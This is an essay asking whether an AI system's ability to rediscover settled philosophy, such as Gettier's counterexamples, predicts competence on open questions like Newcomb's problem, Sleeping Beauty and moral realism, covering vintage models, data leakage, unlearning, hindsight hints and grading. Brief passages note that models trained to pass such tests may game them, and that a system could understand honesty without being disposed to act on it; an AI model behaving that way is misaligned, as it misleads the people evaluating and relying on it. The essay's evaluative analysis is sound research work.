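# Does rediscovering settled philosophy predict whether AI can answer open questions in alignment?

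## The question and the philosophy behind it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of the work is engineering that can be tested, but some of it depends on philosophical questions: what moral claims are about, how a rational agent should choose, and how an agent should reason about its own place in the world. Philosophers have argued over these questions for decades or longer without agreeing, but an advanced AI system may have to act on some answer.

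An AI system negotiating on behalf of a government might receive a threat, conclude that it should never give in to threats of this kind, even when giving in would do less harm, and supply ten pages of argument. Its operators would then have to decide whether to let it act on that conclusion. They couldn't settle the question by experiment, because the dispute is partly about which outcomes count in favor of a way of making decisions. They couldn't settle it with a proof either, because philosophers disagree about the premises it would need. They could look for a flaw in the argument, but failing to find one wouldn't show that the argument is sound, because the system may be cleverer than they are.

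One way around the difficulty is to test the system on philosophical questions that people have already answered. In a rediscovery test, researchers withhold a past advance (the target) from an AI system and check whether the system can reach it from what people knew before. Success would seem to justify some trust in the system on questions nobody has answered, but it is not obvious how much, or why.

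### Why an AI would need philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith treats philosophy as the way people decide whether an old concept covers a new case. People have firm judgments about honesty or harm in familiar situations. Philosophers propose general accounts of those concepts, test them on unfamiliar situations, and revise the account or the judgment when the two conflict. Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem in out-of-distribution generalization, which means behaving well on inputs unlike those in training. Advanced AI systems will meet many such inputs, sometimes when they can't ask a person what to do.

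Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. Suppose a system can predict how a listener will respond to every possible phrasing of a question. It can't find out whether its influence is acceptable just by asking, because one phrasing will get a yes and another a no. It needs its own account of where persuasion becomes manipulation, and human philosophers have not worked out a very good one.

Carlsmith limits the claim. Recognizing that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives takes no sophisticated philosophy, and people don't have to solve ethics before they build anything. Carlsmith also expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of good philosophy more or less by default, though perhaps later than would be useful. Carlsmith worries less about capability, meaning what a system can do when it tries, than about disposition, meaning what it tends to do when left to itself.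 For example, a system could know exactly how thoughtful people would extend the concept of honesty but have no inclination to extend it that way.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on cryptography, decision theory and AI safety, is more worried about the capability. Dai imagines a superintelligent system that is otherwise aligned, partway through a period of very fast change. It has to decide which alliances to join, how to bargain, whether to modify itself, how to respond to threats, and what it owes to other AIs. Many of these decisions depend on philosophy. The system can't leave them to its user, who may be no good at philosophy either, and it may not be able to predict what the user would conclude after long thought.

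This scenario reflects a more general worry that AI philosophy will lag behind AI science. Dai expects this because people have usable, explicit accounts of what good mathematics and good science are. Mathematics has axiomatic set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, a formal description of ideal prediction from data. These accounts are incomplete, but philosophy has nothing comparable, and philosophers use methods they can't fully describe. It would be a little surprising if the same method of building AI worked equally well for philosophy and science. In an interview with the research organization Forethought, Dai discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably fall dangerously far behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

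The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and in *Can AI do philosophy?* puts the odds at perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. But Dai also argues that people won't rely on a system they can see is bad at philosophy, whereas if systems appear to improve but haven't improved enough, many more people will rely on them and will be hard to dissuade. A rediscovery test that was too easy to pass could do harm by encouraging this misplaced reliance.

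### Three problems

**Metaethics** is the study of what moral claims are about and whether anything makes them true. Its central dispute is about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels. Anti-realists deny this. Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. If realists are right, the question has an answer that everyone could be getting wrong, and a sufficiently able AI might discover it. If anti-realists are right, there may be several consistent ways to extend human moral practice to the pigs, and no further fact that makes one of them correct. People might still care a great deal whether an AI extended the practice their way.

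That is why Carlsmith writes of "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy. An AI that reasons carefully to an alien moral conclusion might have discovered something people should heed, or it might have departed from anything they value. Which of these is true depends partly on metaethics.

**Decision theory** is the study of how a rational agent should choose. Its best-known puzzle is Newcomb's problem. A player faces a clear box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. If it predicted that the player would take only the closed box, it put the million inside; otherwise it left the box empty.

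If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take one box average $990,000 and players who take both average $11,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by what the act is evidence for. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so the evidential theorist takes one box, and would do so with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it causes, and the choice can't change what the predictor has already put in the box. If the probability that the million is there is *q*, one box is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and both are worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is, so the causal theorist takes both. Functional decision theory (FDT), a newer rival, evaluates what follows from one's decision procedure giving a certain output. The predictor's forecast depended on that same procedure, so the functional theorist takes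 one box.

One-boxers often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. The dialogue *Newcomb University* uses the objection's usual name, "Why ain'cha rich?", and cites discussions of it from 1981 to 2018. Causal theorists answer that the predictor decided in advance to reward a certain type of person, and that nobody standing in front of the boxes can become that type by leaving the $1,000 behind. Both sides agree about how much each type of player wins, so neither would learn anything from running the game a million times. This makes the problem a good example of a question that experiments can't decide.

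An AI may face Newcomb's problem more often than people do, because a counterpart that can read its code or run a copy of it can predict its choices fairly well. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the wrong approach to decision theory could be catastrophic in conflict and negotiation, and Dai has similar worries about threats and commitments.

**Anthropics** is the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists as a particular observer at a particular place and time. The standard puzzle is Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

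"Halfers" answer one-half, arguing that the coin is fair and that Beauty learns nothing new when she wakes, since she knew all along that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" answer one-third. They argue that in a thousand runs, about 500 awakenings would follow heads and 1,000 would follow tails, so one awakening in three follows heads.

Carlsmith's essay leaves out anthropics. The reason to include it is that Beauty's situation, though strange for a person, is ordinary for software, which operators can copy, stop, and restart without its memories. A trading program might have a record that its owner flipped a fair coin to decide whether to run one copy of it or a thousand. Given that the program is running, a thirder would consider a thousand copies a thousand times more likely than one, while a halfer would keep the odds even. A thousand copies selling at once would move the market,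 so the program has to assign probabilities to the two cases before it can trade sensibly.

### How much philosophers disagree

An open question here is one on which informed specialists still disagree and which there is no accepted way to settle. All three problems qualify, as survey figures show. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey from late 2020 in which 1,785 academic philosophers, 23% of those invited, said which views they accepted or leaned toward. The figures below for all respondents come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, and those for specialists come from a forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey results*. Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so some totals exceed 100%.

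| Question | All who gave an answer | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 39.0%, one box 31.2%, other 30.8% (1,071 people) | Decision theorists: two boxes 73%, one box 21% (48 people) |
| Sleeping Beauty | One-third 27.7%, one-half 18.7%, other 53.6% (429 people) | Decision theorists: one-third 54%, one-half 8% (13 people) |
| Moral realism | Realism 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1%, other 12.7% (1,719 people) | Meta-ethicists: realism 68%, anti-realism 22% (94 people) |

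These measures are rough because specialists in metaphysics and epistemology answered the survey more readily than others did, and the Sleeping Beauty figures for decision theorists come from just seven thirders and one halfer. About 40% of all the philosophers who responded on Sleeping Beauty were undecided. That may well be the most sensible position, but Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that one-third is right.

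Moral realism looks closest to a consensus, but the majority who accept it disagree about what kind of facts moral facts are. When a smaller group chose among five accounts of morality, none got as much as a third. Naturalist realism, which places moral facts within the natural world, got 31.6%, and non-naturalism, which places them outside it, got 26.6%.

Newcomb's problem raises a different difficulty, because whether an AI's answer matches expert opinion may well depend on which experts are counted. Among decision theorists, a 73% majority favors two-boxing, and an AI could be marked against that answer. But the forum post's author, a contributor to LessWrong, a site where people have long discussed decision theory and AI risk, calls the decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" and notes that LessWrong's own decision theorists disagree with the academic ones.

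Waiting doesn't seem to help much either. Bourget and Chalmers ran an earlier survey in 2009, and among people who answered both surveys, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points in eleven years. Bourget and Chalmers decline to claim that philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

### A settled question, more or less

A question is settled when nearly all specialists accept the same answer. In philosophy that answer is often negative, such as "this definition fails" or "this argument doesn't work". Bentham's Bulldog gives examples of what philosophers have plausibly learned, including that logical positivism, which tied meaning to verification, is false and that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, fails.

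The textbook example is the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which says that a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, and they have good reason to believe it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a very short paper with two counterexamples. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so Smith infers that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief was true and he had good reason for it, but he was right by luck, and most people who hear the story agree that he didn't know.

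Gettier's paper settled only the narrow point that the three conditions aren't sufficient for knowledge. It didn't show what knowledge is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* reports that no analysis has won wide acceptance since.

Some philosophers reject even the narrow result. In the 2020 survey, 23.6% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned toward the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief. That figure covers philosophers in general, and some of them may have had a patched version in mind, but it is too high to say that "nearly all" philosophers reject the definition. McGinn, in *Is Knowledge True Justified Belief?*, still defends it outright, while granting that before Gettier philosophers took it to be "clearly and incontrovertibly correct". So the standard example of a settled question counts as settled only by a loose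 standard. The survey may overstate disagreement in philosophy, since its designers had little reason to ask about matters on which everybody agrees, but a tester looking for settled questions will still have fewer to choose from than in chemistry.

Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, traces the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s among Bertrand Russell, A. J. Ayer and others. Gettier's argument was a surprise, but it belonged to a line of work already under way. An AI that reached it from the literature of 1962 would be finishing work that others had started. That would be a real achievement, but a smaller one than the usual story suggests.

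### The inference

It seems unclear who first proposed a rediscovery test for philosophy. The closest proposal is a plan that Bentham's Bulldog attributes to Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason differently, with some giving more weight to intuition and others to simplicity or fit with data. They would then see which system did best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, the physical sciences or forecasting, and trust that system on questions nobody can check.

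A rediscovery test has the same structure as Shulman's plan but takes its checkable questions from philosophy itself. This brings the test closer to the questions of interest, but the answer key is weaker than the outcomes used to check forecasts. The key is what specialists came to agree on, and as Carlsmith points out, one can still ask whether that consensus is right.

A known answer has one large advantage, though, because a grader of ordinary talent can at least recognize a success. Without a known answer, people may be unable to judge philosophy that is much better than their own. Another episode of Forethought's podcast discusses whether anyone could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy.

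Spelled out, the reasoning from such a success runs as follows.

1. The system reached an advance that the testers had withheld from it.
2. It did so by philosophical ability.
3. The same ability is what open questions need.
4. So the success is evidence of philosophical competence on open questions.

Philosophical competence here means the ability to make real progress on questions with no agreed method for answering them, and it includes knowing when to stay uncertain.

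Step 1 fails if the testers didn't fully withhold the advance. The usual cause is leakage, in which information from after the cutoff date reaches the model through its training data, its later training or the prompt. A subtler problem is the hindsight hint, in which testers who know the answer select or phrase the relevant facts so that they point toward it. The system then reaches the target with unintended help, which also undermines step 2.

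Step 2 can also fail without such an accident. A system might produce two hundred objections to a definition, one of which happens to be Gettier's, and leave the grader to pick it out. And once developers select or train models to pass such tests, a pass may reflect that selection or training more than the ability. This is the Goodhart effect, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

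The argument depends most on step 3, which has the least support. Settled problems may have been settled because they were easier, in which case they don't represent the open ones. This objection is called selection for tractability. The kind of work may also differ. Gettier had to find a case that nobody had tested against the definition of knowledge, whereas people who argue about Newcomb's problem already know the full case and most of the arguments but disagree about what the case shows. A test scored against known answers also gives a system no credit for concluding that the evidence doesn't decide the question, which could be the competent answer on Sleeping Beauty.

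The conclusion in step 4 is a matter of degree, so even someone who grants the first three steps has to ask how strong the evidence is. One way to judge this is to check whether success on known answers has accompanied real discovery in other subjects. Carlsmith's distinction also matters here. A system that finds Gettier's counterexample when a tester asks for one has shown a capability, but its operators would still need to know whether it reasons as carefully when the question comes up during a negotiation and nobody has told it to do philosophy.

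## What a pass would show

A pass should show that the system reached the target through philosophical ability, without having seen it. How strongly it shows this depends on how often systems with that ability would pass and how often systems without it would pass anyway. Suppose a tester initially thinks a system is as likely to have the ability as to lack it. If able systems pass nine times in ten and the others once in ten, a pass should raise the tester's confidence to 90%. If leaks and hints let the others pass six times in ten, the same pass should raise it only to 60%. If able systems would usually fail too, perhaps because the model has read too little to hold a conversation, a failure is almost no evidence that the system lacks the ability.

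The most detailed plan for a rediscovery test comes from science. In the Einstein Test, proposed in May 2026, developers first submit their system's architecture and training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a past breakthrough and assembles a dataset of what people knew before it, which for special relativity would mean before 1905. The system may train on this dataset but no other outside data. The testers give it a problem that scientists of the time faced, such as explaining the behavior of light. A second team of experts acts as its research assistants and supplies the results of any experiment that was feasible at the time. The run ends when the system announces an answer or gives up. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it. The designers hope that a pass would predict new discoveries.

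Nobody seems to have run such a test on philosophy, but there have been attempts in physics. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on a survey by the journal *Nature*, describes some of them. It also describes a suggestion by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to train a model on the knowledge available in 1911 and see whether it finds general relativity. A philosophical version could test whether a model trained on nothing written after 1962 finds Gettier's counterexamples.

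### Choosing the target

The committee first has to decide what counts as Gettier's advance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* explains that the old definition of knowledge required justification because a true belief without good support may as well be a lucky guess. Gettier showed that a belief with good support can still be true by luck.

Gettier explicitly assumed that a person can have good reason to believe something false, and that good reasons for a belief also support whatever the person correctly deduces from it. In his second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. So Smith's belief is true and well supported, but it isn't knowledge.

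Much of this was in print before 1963. In *Human Knowledge* (1948), Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock at the moment it shows the right time. The man has a true belief about the time but doesn't know it. Russell was showing that true belief falls short of knowledge, and he didn't ask whether the man had good reason to trust the clock. If we add one sentence saying that the clock had always been reliable, the case refutes the three-part definition. An example in Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) is even closer, because the man in it infers a truth from a falsehood, as Smith does. He believes that the late Prime Minister's name began with a B because he thinks it was Balfour, but it was Campbell-Bannerman.

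Gettier's method was available too. In 1952 the philosopher Norman Malcolm imagined friends arguing over whether they would find water in a gorge. He varied the speaker's reasons and whether the gorge held water to work out what knowledge requires. Verhaegh notes that Malcolm directed the graduate program at Cornell when Gettier studied there, and Gettier credited him with a "dominant influence" on his development.

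A model trained only on texts available in 1962 would therefore have the definition, the technique, and at least two cases that need only a small addition. It could pass by recalling Russell's clock and adding the missing sentence. But philosophers had Russell's example for fifteen years and don't seem to have used it to challenge the definitions of knowledge that A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm published in 1956 and 1957, so recognizing what it showed can't have been trivial.

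The model's cutoff year matters as much as the target. Before the Second World War, English-language textbooks of epistemology usually treated knowledge and belief as different in kind, and John Cook Wilson, an influential Oxford philosopher, held that a person who knows something doesn't believe it at all. A model with a 1930 cutoff might therefore reject the three-part definition because it makes knowledge a type of belief. A good philosopher of 1930 could have defended that answer, but a grader using Gettier's paper as the answer key would mark it wrong.

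### Keeping it from the system

The cleanest way to withhold Gettier is to use a vintage model, a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. The best-known example is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe in *Introducing talkie* (2026) as the largest they know of. It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1931.

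They filtered out documents that looked anachronistic, but some got through. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal. The larger version still has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to 张, it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured the problem by asking several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and some other correct information 34.5% of the time for events before its cutoff, and almost never for later events. When the graders stopped requiring the year, the figures were 53.3% for earlier events and 0.9% for later ones.

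That is a low rate of leakage, but a single document can give away the target of a rediscovery test. Luo and colleagues' model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff, yet it produced information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both answers to library records that date a journal or series by the year it began, so the filter missed later volumes. Gettier published in *Analysis*, which began in 1933, so a filter with the same flaw and a 1962 cutoff would let his paper in.

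Modern AI can also shape a vintage model after its main training. At that point the model only continues text, and its developers have to teach it to answer questions. Levine and colleagues began with material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and trained talkie toward the ones it rated better. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. A last round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback makes talkie's behavior anachronistic. After it, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote its answers as listicles.

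In philosophy, a modern judge could teach the model more than a prose style. A judge familiar with sixty years of replies to Gettier may well prefer answers that test a definition against imagined cases, which is most of what Gettier did. The model could then learn this method without reading about him. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by building TypewriterLM's training answers almost entirely from words in the historical source passages, though Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples.

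The larger difficulty is that vintage models are weak. On the harder part of ARC, a multiple-choice test of grade-school science, Luo and colleagues report 35.6% for talkie's base model and 27.9% for TypewriterLM. A 3.29-billion-parameter model with a 1900 cutoff got 23.9%, about the score expected from guessing. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, got 51.6%. Talkie also does poorly when questioned about its own period. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, gives talkie's chat version a score of 22.6 for period knowledge and the modern Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.2. But talkie's base version ranked first when the test compared the probabilities that models assigned to candidate answers, so it may have learned more than it can express in its written answers.

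Some of the weakness comes from bad scans. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same computing power, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. They also estimate that they could gather over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT. That would be a big improvement, but vintage models would still be years behind the systems people want to trust.

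There is also no good model with a 1962 cutoff. Levine and colleagues used no text from after 1930 because later works are still in copyright in the United States, so their data leaves out most of what Gettier would have read. Luo and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes one family of models with cutoffs as late as 1963. But these have only 110 million parameters, were trained on newspapers, and were designed to fill in missing words, so there would be no point in asking one for an objection to Ayer.

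Even a strong vintage model with no leaks would be a different system from the one whose philosophy is in question. Passing the Einstein Test would show that the vintage model's architecture and training procedure can produce the ability from old text. The operators of a system trained on the modern web, perhaps by a different procedure, would have to argue separately that their system also has the ability.

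This is one reason to consider removing the target from a modern system instead. Machine unlearning means making a trained model lose chosen information, usually to protect privacy or copyright or to remove dangerous material. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes using it to test discovery. Researchers would choose a result and delete its "forget-closure", which includes direct statements of the result, paraphrases, intermediate steps that entail it, and longer chains of reasoning that lead to it. They would check that the deletion had worked and then ask the model to derive the result again. Yang reports no experiment.

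The obvious danger is deleting too little. As Yang notes, models that appear to have forgotten something can often recover it after a little more training or with the right prompt. To remove Gettier's argument, researchers would have to delete his paper, the many replies to it, the textbooks that cover it, and the many later definitions of knowledge that make sense only as attempts to fix the one he challenged.

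They could also delete too much. Gettier's two assumptions, together with the judgment that Smith doesn't know, entail his conclusion, so the assumptions seem to belong to the forget-closure. But philosophers had both assumptions in 1962, and a system that lost them might fail because it had less to work with than Gettier did. Yang would begin with mathematics and algorithms, where a proof checker or hidden test cases can verify the answer and it is fairly clear which results depend on which.

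Researchers can also leave a modern system intact and disguise the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment in which researchers gave a language model five scientific episodes and asked which of two candidate explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. Guessing would have been right half the time. Three episodes were historical, including relativity against Lorentz's aether, and the researchers had invented the other two. The model had 20 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading systems. It saw each episode twelve times with the real names and twelve times with every name replaced.

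| Episode | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

When the researchers also withheld the statistics on how well each explanation fit the data, the model was right in 53% of trials. The researchers interpret the pattern as recall rather than judgment, though they make no claim beyond these five episodes. Recall would explain why accuracy fell to chance on quasicrystals but didn't fall at all on relativity, where the model could recognize Einstein's formula whatever the researchers called its variables.

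But recognition of history can't explain the drop in the invented episodes, which was the largest, because they had no history to recognize. Arbitrary labels may be harder to reason with than ordinary words. If so, that could also explain some of the drop in the historical episodes, but the experiment can't show how much.

The same trick would probably work badly on Gettier. Renaming Smith and Jones wouldn't disguise the problem, because the question of whether justified true belief is enough for knowledge is about as recognizable as Einstein's formula. Replacing the word "knowledge" with an invented one would hide more, but the system needs its understanding of "knowledge" to judge whether Smith knows anything.

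Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests a simpler approach: test a model on a discovery too recent to be in its training data, so developers wouldn't have to filter old text or delete anything. This could work well in chemistry, but philosophers often take years to agree that an argument succeeds, and by then it will be in the next models' training data.

### Asking the question

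The Einstein Test allows testers to give the system initial guidance but warns against an unintended "guiding hand", its term for a hindsight hint. Such a hint needn't contain information from after the cutoff, so a search for leaks could miss it.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 to see whether it could reach quantum mechanics and relativity. This is the 3.29-billion-parameter model that did no better than guessing on the science test. 张 reports that Hla's prompts told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and about Einstein's elevator, a thought experiment about a person in a closed box who can't tell gravity from acceleration. The elevator was an important step toward general relativity, so including it gave away part of what the model was supposed to discover.

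The training contained hints as well. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes further training that rewarded the model for reasoning about why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain observations such as the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation and radioactive decay. Physicists in 1899 had no list of which anomalies would matter. The card reports a physics score of 0.58 for this version, without explaining the scale, and lists a later version, v11, as the best.

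Even with this help, the model mostly failed. Its most interesting answer was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop this further. A stronger model might have fully succeeded with the same prompts, and it would then have been hard to tell how much of the physics came from Hla.

A few benchmarks try to limit the tester's influence. *Reconstruction* (2026) notes that several earlier rediscovery tests, in chemistry and other fields, supplied background and inspiration taken from the paper the model was supposed to rediscover. Its own test supplies only the paper's bibliography, with identifying details removed and nothing later than the paper itself. This gives away less, but the choice of sources still reflects the discovery. Gettier cited Ayer and Chisholm for their definitions and suggested in a footnote that Plato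 might have held a similar one. A system that received just those works would find versions of the same definition together, with most of the other 170 or so articles on knowledge from 1945 to 1962 already excluded.

The wording of the question can help the model even more. A tester could ask the 1962 model to describe someone who has a true and well-supported belief but lacks knowledge, which reveals that such a case exists and what it has to contain. If the tester asked only whether Ayer's definition was correct, the model would have to decide whether to look for a counterexample, and what kind. If the tester instead supplied the recent literature and asked for something worth publishing, the model would first have to identify the definition as worth attacking, even though most people found it acceptable.

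In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) makes a similar distinction in physics. Zahavy argues that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's starting assumptions, but that forming those assumptions is the bottleneck and language models are structurally incapable of it. The last claim looks too strong. In May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, quoted by 张, called this real conceptual progress. But Zahavy is right that a tester who supplies the starting point has already done part of the task.

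Finding Gettier's counterexample after being asked for one would be a modest achievement. The system has to understand the definition well enough to construct a case that satisfies all three conditions but in which the belief is true by luck. Students who have learned a simple recipe (start with a well-supported false belief and deduce something that happens to be true) can produce new cases in minutes. Nobody knows how hard the task is for someone who has been asked the question but hasn't seen the recipe. Testers could find out by giving the same prompt to people who have never studied philosophy. If a third of them found a counterexample within an hour, a pass by an AI would show very little.

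The research assistants could also give away part of the answer. In physics, they can run an experiment and report the result. The closest equivalent in Gettier's argument is the judgment that Smith doesn't know, and a system might reasonably ask its assistants whether they share it. But philosophers today learned that answer as students, so if they supply it, they tell the system that its counterexample works, which Gettier had to judge for himself.

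### Scoring the answer

Physicists can often show that two sets of equations are equivalent, but it is harder to specify what would count as equivalent to Gettier's paper. Russell's clock with the extra sentence should count, even though the story is different from Gettier's. A remark that good evidence can mislead people shouldn't count, because that was already well known. The grader has to check that the person in the story has a true belief and good reason for it, but still doesn't have knowledge.

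The number of attempts matters too. If a system has a 1% chance of finding a genuine counterexample on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one in a hundred attempts. When Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could learn to program from a few examples, they counted a problem as solved if any of a hundred attempts worked. That is reasonable for programming, where a computer can pick out the attempt that runs. In philosophy, picking out the good objection is a large part of the task, so a better test would require the system to submit one answer and explain why it is the best.

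A good system can also fail by giving a different answer. When researchers gave language models problems drawn from 1,214 AI papers, the models solved over 70% of them but matched the published solution less often. An able philosopher given the case of Smith and his Ford might reply that Smith's reasons weren't good enough, because real justification can't rest on a falsehood. This saves the definition by making justification more demanding, and philosophers have defended replies like this. The Einstein Test gives credit for answers that go beyond the historical one, but someone would have to decide whether this one does, and philosophers wouldn't all agree.

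Graders can also be too generous. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an example from physics. A simplified description of a physical system should be able to predict its own future, and the researchers tested this requirement on a "description" that sets everything to zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, because a quantity that is always zero is easy to predict. It always failed a second requirement, that the description preserve things physicists can observe.

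The philosophical counterpart would be an answer that looks like a counterexample but isn't one. In one such story, Smith, with no evidence, guesses correctly that Brown is in Barcelona. Smith doesn't know it, but the old definition of knowledge already gives that result, so the story isn't a counterexample. Testers could mix stories like this in with the system's answers and count how many of the stories the graders accept. They could also ask the system to assess claims that most philosophers still accept, such as the claim that nobody can know something false. A system that confidently claims to refute these too has learned to produce objections but can't tell which ones succeed.

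The same paper recommends taking an accepted result and checking a consequence of it that played no part in its acceptance. In Gettier's case, testers could change one detail and see whether the system's judgment changes as it should. If Smith has just read a trustworthy letter that Brown sent from Barcelona, he does know that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, even though he is wrong about the Ford.

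Testers could then repair the definition, for instance by adding that the belief mustn't rest on any falsehood, and ask the model whether the repair works. Philosophers tried that repair soon after 1963 and then found cases that seem to defeat it, though they agree less about those cases than about the original ones. This later work would also be withheld from a model with a 1962 cutoff, so the testers would have a series of related targets. A lucky guess or a single leaked paper would be much less likely to explain success on the whole series than success on the first target.

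## The case that the ability carries over

Suppose a test has gone as well as it could. A model with a 1962 cutoff has found a counterexample to the old definition of knowledge, with no leaks or hints, and has identified the flaws in the later repairs. Its operators now want its advice on how to respond to threats. To rely on that advice, they need step 3 of the inference, the claim that answering open questions takes the same ability as rediscovering settled answers. No one seems to have published a full defense of this step, but several people have made supporting arguments while discussing other topics.

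### One ability for both kinds of question

Bentham's Bulldog points out that evolution never selected for true philosophical beliefs, since being right about Newcomb's problem didn't help anyone have more children. Evolution gave people a general ability to reason and a stock of intuitions because these helped them survive and reproduce, and people later used both on philosophy. Gettier had only these to work with, as do the people who argue about Newcomb's problem. Evolution could hardly have produced separate faculties for the questions philosophers would eventually agree on and for the rest.

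People also know a lot that they could never check. One example from Bentham's Bulldog is that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago looking old. So human reason can work even where checking is impossible.

This is a good reason to think that people use the same faculties on settled and open questions, but a weaker reason to think that the faculties work equally well on both, because the same faculty can succeed at one task and fail at another.

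Bentham's Bulldog similarly concedes that careful reasoning may only make a person's beliefs more consistent, in which case someone who starts with the wrong beliefs stays wrong. Consistency is nearly enough for Gettier's problem. The definition of knowledge as justified true belief implies that Smith knows, almost everyone judges that he doesn't, and a reasoner who notices the conflict has most of the answer. But in Newcomb's problem, one-boxers and two-boxers each already have a consistent view. A system that was mainly good at spotting inconsistencies could therefore do very well on Gettier's problem and have little to add on Newcomb's.

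The comparison with people is also less reassuring for a system that learned from philosophy. Human reasoning evolved before there were philosophy papers, but a language model trained on thousands of counterexamples and replies may have learned to produce those and not much else.

A separate argument is that every settled question was once open, and somebody had to answer it before there was agreement about the answer. When serious philosophers defended logical positivism in the 1930s, its critics had no agreed method and no assurance that the profession would come to agree with them. People working on open questions today are in the same position. If philosophers settle Newcomb's problem in 2050, testers in 2060 will list it with Gettier's as a settled question, even though the people who settled it were working on an open one.

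Gettier is an awkward example of this because he overturned a consensus, which may take different skills from resolving a dispute. A tester who relies on the historical argument would do better with a target that was in dispute at the cutoff, such as positivism in 1935. The argument also assumes that the questions philosophers settled are a fair sample of those that were open at the time. That is doubtful if philosophy consists of the questions left over after people find methods for answering the rest.

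### Whether philosophy has a method of its own

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks the methods of philosophy differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from one another. *Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking* (Williamson 2005) applies this view to Gettier's cases. On his account, we judge that Smith lacks knowledge by using our general ability to work out what would be true if things were different, rather than a special kind of insight. People use the same ability when they ask whether they would have caught the train if they had left earlier.

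Williamson (2019), in *Armchair Philosophy*, adds that people need to be fairly reliable at such judgments, or they would make too many bad choices, and that skill at thought experiments is a by-product of this reliability. Long-forgotten experience also shapes how people apply words like "see" and "know", so armchair philosophy still draws on contact with the world.

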